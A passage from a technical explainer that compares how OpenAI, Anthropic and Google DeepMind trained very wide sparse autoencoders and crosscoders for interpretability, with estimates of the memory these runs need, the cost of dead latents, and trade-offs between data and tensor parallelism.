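Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. All three used activations from halfway through the model's residual stream, the running representation that each layer reads and adds to. They chose the residual stream partly because it is narrower than the hidden layer of an MLP block, which reduces the compute needed.

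Anthropic used scaling laws to choose how many steps to train its 34-million-latent autoencoder. In smaller runs, it varied the number of latents and training steps and found which combination gave the lowest loss for each compute budget. The best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so if the trend holds at larger budgets, a hundred times the compute would call for more than ten times as many latents, and more than ten times the parameter memory.

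*Scaling Monosemanticity* doesn't give the number or type of accelerators, the batch size, or how Anthropic divided the parameters. Anthropic also withheld the size of Claude 3 Sonnet for safety and competitive reasons. For training details, the paper cites Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*, a collection of informal research notes published in April 2024. Gao and colleagues list the training recipe in those notes among work that used batches of 2,048 or 4,096 tokens, but the 34-million-latent run may have used a different batch size.

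Strad's *4 Lessons from Anthropic on Scaling Interpretability* summarizes a recorded discussion among Anthropic's researchers. Their earlier dictionaries ran on a single GPU, but the larger ones needed several, so the team had to work out how to distribute the parameters. The summary doesn't describe their solution, which could have been tensor parallelism, FSDP applied to blocks of latents, or a combination of methods.

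Anthropic also published an engineering post, *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*. *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary of the post by the consultancy OwnYourAI, covers two problems, neither of which concerns where the dictionary's weights are stored. One was finding the texts that activate each of millions of latents. The other was shuffling 100 TB of activations so that neighboring tokens from the same text didn't arrive together.

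Work outside the dictionary itself, such as shuffling the dataset, can be substantial. Anthropic's first method reread the entire dataset for every shuffled file. For 1,024 files of about 100 GB each, that would mean reading roughly 100 PB. The team replaced it with a multi-pass shuffle. If the first pass scatters the vectors randomly among 32 groups and the second scatters each group among 32 files, the program reads only 200 TB.

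If we assume that Claude 3 Sonnet's d is also 8,192 and that Anthropic used 32-bit Adam, the three dictionaries would need 256 GiB, 1 TiB and 8 TiB for their weights, gradients and moments. With a batch of 4,096 tokens, the pre-activations of the widest would add 512 GiB, and the total would fill about 110 H100s. The smallest would need four. These estimates are consistent with Strad's account of a team that had outgrown single GPUs, but they don't show how many GPUs Anthropic used.

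### Memory spent on dead latents

A dead latent takes up as much training memory as a live one, including 256 KiB for its weights, gradients and moments at d = 8,192.

Gao and colleagues put the number of live latents in Anthropic's widest dictionary at 12 million. The other 21.6 million, which were dead, would have taken 5.1 TiB of the estimated 8 TiB of memory, enough to fill about 67 H100s. Dead latents take 64% of the memory for any value of d. The table uses the rounded percentages that OpenAI and Anthropic report and assumes d = 8,192 for both language models.

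| Dictionary | Dead latents | Live latents | Weights, gradient and moments | Part used by dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2^20 | 2% | 1.0 million | 256 GiB | 5 GiB |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2^22 | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 TiB | 358 GiB |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, 2^25 | 65% | 11.7 million | 8 TiB | 5.2 TiB |
| GPT-4, 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million | 4 TiB | 287 GiB |

Anthropic's step from 4 to 34 million latents multiplied the memory by eight but the number of live latents by only 4.3. OpenAI's dictionary had more live latents than Anthropic's widest dictionary, in half the estimated memory. Preventing dead latents can therefore save more memory than storing the optimizer's moments in 16 bits, at least in a run where most latents would otherwise die. In OpenAI's tests, up to 90% of the latents died without countermeasures.

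Not all of Anthropic's 5 TiB was wasted, though. A working latent that activates on average once in 100 million tokens would have a 90% chance of never activating in the ten million tokens that Templeton and colleagues sampled. The published percentages also describe only the end of the run, so some latents counted as dead may have been useful earlier in training.

Deleting dead latents during training would free their memory, and tensor parallelism would make this fairly simple. Suppose 512 shards each hold 65,536 latents, and 65% of them die at random. Each shard would keep about 22,900 live latents, with a standard deviation of 122. Each accelerator could delete its own dead latents and the shards would stay almost equal in size, so no weights would have to move between them. However, deleted latents can't revive. OpenAI instead keeps dead latents in memory and uses an extra loss to train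 them back into use.

Deleting dead latents is safer after training. Anthropic's widest dictionary would shrink from 1 TiB to 366 GiB, in 16-bit precision and at the assumed d, if it kept only its 12 million live latents.

### Google DeepMind's groups of TPUs

Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind released more than 2,000 dictionaries for the Gemma 2 models, most with far fewer than a million latents. Separate dictionaries don't need to communicate with each other, so the team could run many small jobs instead of one job across hundreds of chips.

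Most of these jobs used eight TPUv3 chips in a 4 × 2 arrangement. Some, especially those for the widest dictionaries, used the newer TPUv5p in groups of four (2 × 2 × 1) or sixteen (2 × 2 × 4). These dimensions describe how the chips are physically connected, not the number of data-parallel replicas or tensor shards.

Memory is a likely reason for using the newer chips. For 2^20 latents on Gemma 2 9B, the weights, gradient and moments take 112 GiB, and each array of pre-activations takes 16 GiB. If the code held eight such arrays, as in the Goodfire measurements, the total would be 240 GiB. Split across eight TPUv3 chips, that is 30 GiB per chip. Each chip has about 32 GB, so training would barely fit, if at all. Split across four TPUv5p chips, it is 60 GiB per chip, and each has about 95 GB.

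Speed was probably another reason. At 131,072 latents, eight TPUv3 chips took 45 ms per batch, so 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096 would take about 24 hours. The million-latent dictionaries trained on 16 billion tokens. If step time grows in proportion to width, training one would take 16 days on the same eight chips. Sixteen TPUv5p chips have about 7.5 times the nominal computing speed, so they would take a little over two days.

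At the reported utilization of 50.8%, the chips did useful arithmetic at about half their peak speed. Lieberum and colleagues don't say which model this example used, but it was probably Gemma 2 9B. Six dense multiplications at that model's d of 3,584 take 23 trillion operations per batch. Eight TPUv3 chips, at a nominal 123 trillion operations per second each, could do 44 trillion in 45 ms, so utilization would be 52%. With Gemma 2 2B's smaller d, it would be only 33%.

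### How much data parallelism the chips need

Lieberum and colleagues recommend the smallest degree of data parallelism at which the host-to-device transfer takes slightly less time than the update. The host can then copy the next batch to the chips while they process the current one, so the copying adds no time. Splitting the batch further would only make the gradient all-reduce slower.

In a worked example, let each chip receive its tokens directly from the host at H bytes per second, and let F be the speed at which it actually computes. With D replicas, a chip receives B/D tokens of 4d bytes each. It then performs about 12d operations for every token and every latent on its shard. The two times are

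transfer: 4(B/D)d / H

update: 12(B/D)(n/T)d / F.

The transfer is shorter when

n/T > F / (3H).

B, D and d cancel, so the rule requires only that each chip hold enough latents. An activation vector takes the same time to arrive however many latents a chip holds, but a chip with more latents does more work on each vector. When the number of chips is fixed, adding replicas helps only because it reduces the number of tensor shards, which puts more latents on each chip.

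If we assume H is 2 GB/s and take F to be about 64 trillion operations per second, as the 45 ms example implies, each chip needs at least 10,700 latents. The table applies the rule to eight chips and d = 3,584, with update times scaled from the 45 ms measurement.

| Latents | Update | Smallest suitable D | Transfer | Tensor shards T | Latents per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 5.6 ms | 8 | 3.7 ms | 1 | 16,384 |
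| 32,768 | 11.3 ms | 4 | 7.3 ms | 2 | 16,384 |
| 65,536 | 22.5 ms | 2 | 14.7 ms | 4 | 16,384 |
| 131,072 | 45 ms | 1 | 29.4 ms | 8 | 16,384 |
| 2^20 | 360 ms | 1 | 29.4 ms | 8 | 131,072 |

With these assumptions, the rule gives pure data parallelism at 16,384 latents, mixed grids at 32,768 and 65,536, and pure tensor parallelism from 131,072 upwards. Google DeepMind also used as much data parallelism as possible at 16,384 latents, but it used "maximal" tensor parallelism at every other width. Either "maximal" means as much as the transfers allowed, or the real transfer and update times differed from those in the example. Fixed delays, for instance, would make updates for narrow dictionaries slower than the table assumes.

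Storing activations in 16 bits would halve the threshold. A faster chip with the same connection to its host would raise it, and so would sparse code, which does less work per token. If sparse code leaves only the encoder's forward multiplication, the condition becomes n/T > 2F/H. For OpenAI's run, with 400 trillion operations per second and a guess of 25 GB/s from the host, each GPU would need 32,000 latents. A pure 512-way split leaves 32,768 on each, right at the threshold. OpenAI could have avoided this limit with data parallelism, or by having each GPU load part of the batch and share it over the faster links between GPUs.

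### Keeping the chips supplied with activations

The host can pass on activations only as fast as it receives them. Lieberum and colleagues stored activations on disk in 32-bit precision, and a single dictionary on Gemma 2 9B needed more than 1 GiB of activations per second. In the 45 ms example, 4,096 vectors take up 59 MB and would have to arrive at about 1.2 GiB per second, which is consistent with that figure.

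Training several dictionaries on the same layer would multiply the disk reads, so Google DeepMind had the training jobs share the reads. For each layer, several servers each read one continuous part of the data and kept a buffer of batches in memory. The jobs requested batches from these buffers. When a slow job fell too far behind, the servers reread the data to supply what it had missed. Jobs could therefore see different data, or the same data in a different order, which makes comparisons between them slightly less exact.

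The alternative is to run the language model during training and never store its activations. Activations for eight billion tokens from one layer of Gemma 2 9B take up about 100 TiB, and the whole project stored about 20 PiB. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually cost a tenth or less of what it would cost to compute them again. Storage therefore suited their project, which retrained dictionaries with many sparsity settings. For a single run with settings chosen in advance, they consider it better to compute activations during training.

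### Dictionaries that cover several layers

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, its set of dictionaries for the Gemma 3 models, in December 2025. McDougall and colleagues used the same chip arrangements and sharding as before for single-layer dictionaries, which include million-latent dictionaries for all five model sizes, up to Gemma 3 27B. They also kept the batch size at 4,096.

The new layout was for dictionaries that cover several layers. They trained cross-layer transcoders for the two smallest models. They also trained crosscoders, which reconstruct the activations of several layers at once, on four layers of every model. In their version, each latent reads from one layer and can write to that layer and the later ones, so latents from the first of the four layers have four decoder vectors and those from the last have one.

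If the 2^20 latents of a crosscoder on Gemma 3 27B are divided equally among its four layers, the latents have one encoder vector and an average of 2.5 decoder vectors each, for a total of 19.7 billion parameters. With 32-bit Adam, the weights, gradient and moments take 294 GiB, compared with 168 GiB for a single-layer dictionary of the same width. Google DeepMind doesn't say how many chips the job used, but with sixteen it would take about 18 GiB per chip.

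McDougall and colleagues split the decoder weights over many devices and used as little data parallelism as possible to avoid large all-reduces. In the example, the gradient takes 79 GB, while the reconstructions of all four layers for one batch take 352 MB, 224 times less. They also used a variant of OpenAI's sparse kernels, which made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square. They don't say whether they split the decoder by latent or along d.

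They avoided some of the computation by starting from finished single-layer dictionaries, which train faster and are easier to parallelize. Their method copied latents from each dictionary into the new one, beginning with the earliest layer, and marked the most similar latents in later layers so that it wouldn't pick the same concept again. Training then began with a high target for the number of active latents and lowered it over 50,000 steps. Because the copied latents were already trained, the multi-device layout had to handle only the final stage of learning, although the larger number of active latents at the start of that stage would have made sparse decoding less efficient.

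### The published configurations side by side

ByteDance's 2026 cross-layer transcoder, described earlier, has about 1.18 million latents in total across its 36 layers. The table below covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. "Not disclosed" means their published descriptions of the runs give no figure, and an asterisk marks an estimate that assumes d = 8,192.

| | OpenAI, 2024 | Anthropic, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025, several layers |
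|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Gemma 3, five sizes |
| Largest number of latents | 16 million | 33,554,432 | 1,048,576 | about 1 million |
| Activation width d | not disclosed | not disclosed | 2,304 and 3,584 | up to 5,376 per layer |
| Accelerators | GPUs, type and total not disclosed | several GPUs, type and number not disclosed | 8 TPUv3, or 4 or 16 TPUv5p | "many devices", number not disclosed |
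| Tensor parallelism | 512-way sharding | not disclosed | maximal above 16,384 latents | decoder split over many devices |
| Data parallelism | used, but degree in the largest run not disclosed | not disclosed | maximal at 16,384 latents, otherwise only as needed for transfers | minimal |
| Tokens per batch | 131,072 in most experiments | not disclosed | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Training tokens, widest dictionary | 40 billion | not disclosed | 16 billion | not disclosed |
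| Weights, gradient and moments in 32-bit | 4 TiB* | 8 TiB* | 72 and 112 GiB | 294 GiB for the crosscoder example |
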